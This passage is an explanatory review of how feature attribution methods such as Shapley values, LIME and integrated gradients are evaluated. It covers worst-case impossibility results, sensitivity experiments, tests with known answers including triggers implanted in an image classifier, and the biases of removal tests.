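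The proof requires inputs that take a range of values, not just on and off, and a baseline or background that includes values outside the range the user asks about. The class of models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear pieces outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the scores do reveal the slope.

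The theorem therefore concerns the worst case, and a method could still work for most networks that people train. It is about what users can infer from methods that satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy them. It also leaves open how well the scores measure what they were designed to measure, which is how much of the difference from the baseline each input accounts for.

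Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores predicted which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to random on images.

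These results do not carry over directly to explanations of whole superpixels. The image tests were about single pixels, while the software estimated Shapley values by hiding groups of pixels. The version of LIME in the tests also had an advantage on questions about small changes, because it measured them directly by adding noise to the input instead of switching parts off.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on the changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit change in an input, and we want to detect a change of more than 0.01 when the input moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, n random trials detect it with a probability of at least

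1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ

which is 92% for five model calls. The number of calls grows exponentially when several inputs may change together. For ten inputs, they estimate about 20,000 calls for a detection rate above 90%.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to evaluate attributions is to explain a model whose important inputs are known. To test LIME this way, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per prediction. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the inputs that a small text model uses, but it does not test whether the scores have the right sizes. Deep networks also tend to have more interactions between inputs than these models.

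Researchers can check attributions against a known answer by implanting triggers, which are input features they know affect the network's output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested whether 16 attribution methods could locate 12 triggers implanted in an image classifier. The methods often failed, even on images that contained the trigger. Finding an unknown fault would be harder, because the user would first need an image that shows it.

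For language models, the "known" answer is often less certain. Even when SPEX recovers the sentences that people labelled as necessary, the model may have relied on something else. Acting on an explanation and measuring the result is a stronger test. In 2025, Kang and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by deleting a sentence with many negative scores. Butler and colleagues used interactions to decide which attention heads to keep, and those heads did better on new questions than other choices.

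Liu's 2026 experiment comes closest to providing complete ground truth, since it measured every combination of the agent's components. A developer who added structured reasoning to tool use because structured reasoning had a positive Shapley value would have made the agent worse. The value contained no error from sampling masks, but it averages a component's effect over all combinations, and that average can differ from the effect in a particular agent.

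### Removal tests

When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers often use a removal test, in which they remove inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and run the network after each removal. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring inputs first. In other versions, researchers remove random sets of inputs and check how well the scores predict the output.

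Removal tests favour methods that mask inputs the same way the test does. For example, with LIME's default baseline for images, a patch of blue sky scores near zero even if the network relies on it. Removing the sky in a test with the same baseline also has almost no effect, which appears to confirm the score. A test that paints the sky black might show a large effect.

Which method does best can also depend on the choice of masks. For fever and cough, the surrogate's mean squared error over all four masks is 4 for LIME with equal weights and 8 for KernelSHAP. If the test uses only the patient and the baseline, the error is still 4 for LIME but 0 for KernelSHAP. Similarly, occlusion is certain to do best on a test that removes one input at a time with occlusion's own baseline, because the output changes measured in that test are occlusion's scores.

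Masking removes information, but the output may also fall because the masked input, such as a photograph with half its patches painted grey, looks unlike anything the network saw in training. One remedy is to remove the highest-scoring inputs from the training data as well, train a new network, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network has been trained on masked images, but this tests a different network, which may have learned to rely on inputs that the original ignored.

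Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, cite evidence that which method is best depends on the measure of explanation quality. The methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5. Repeating a removal test with a second baseline and several mask sizes shows whether a method's advantage depends on its masks matching those of the test.
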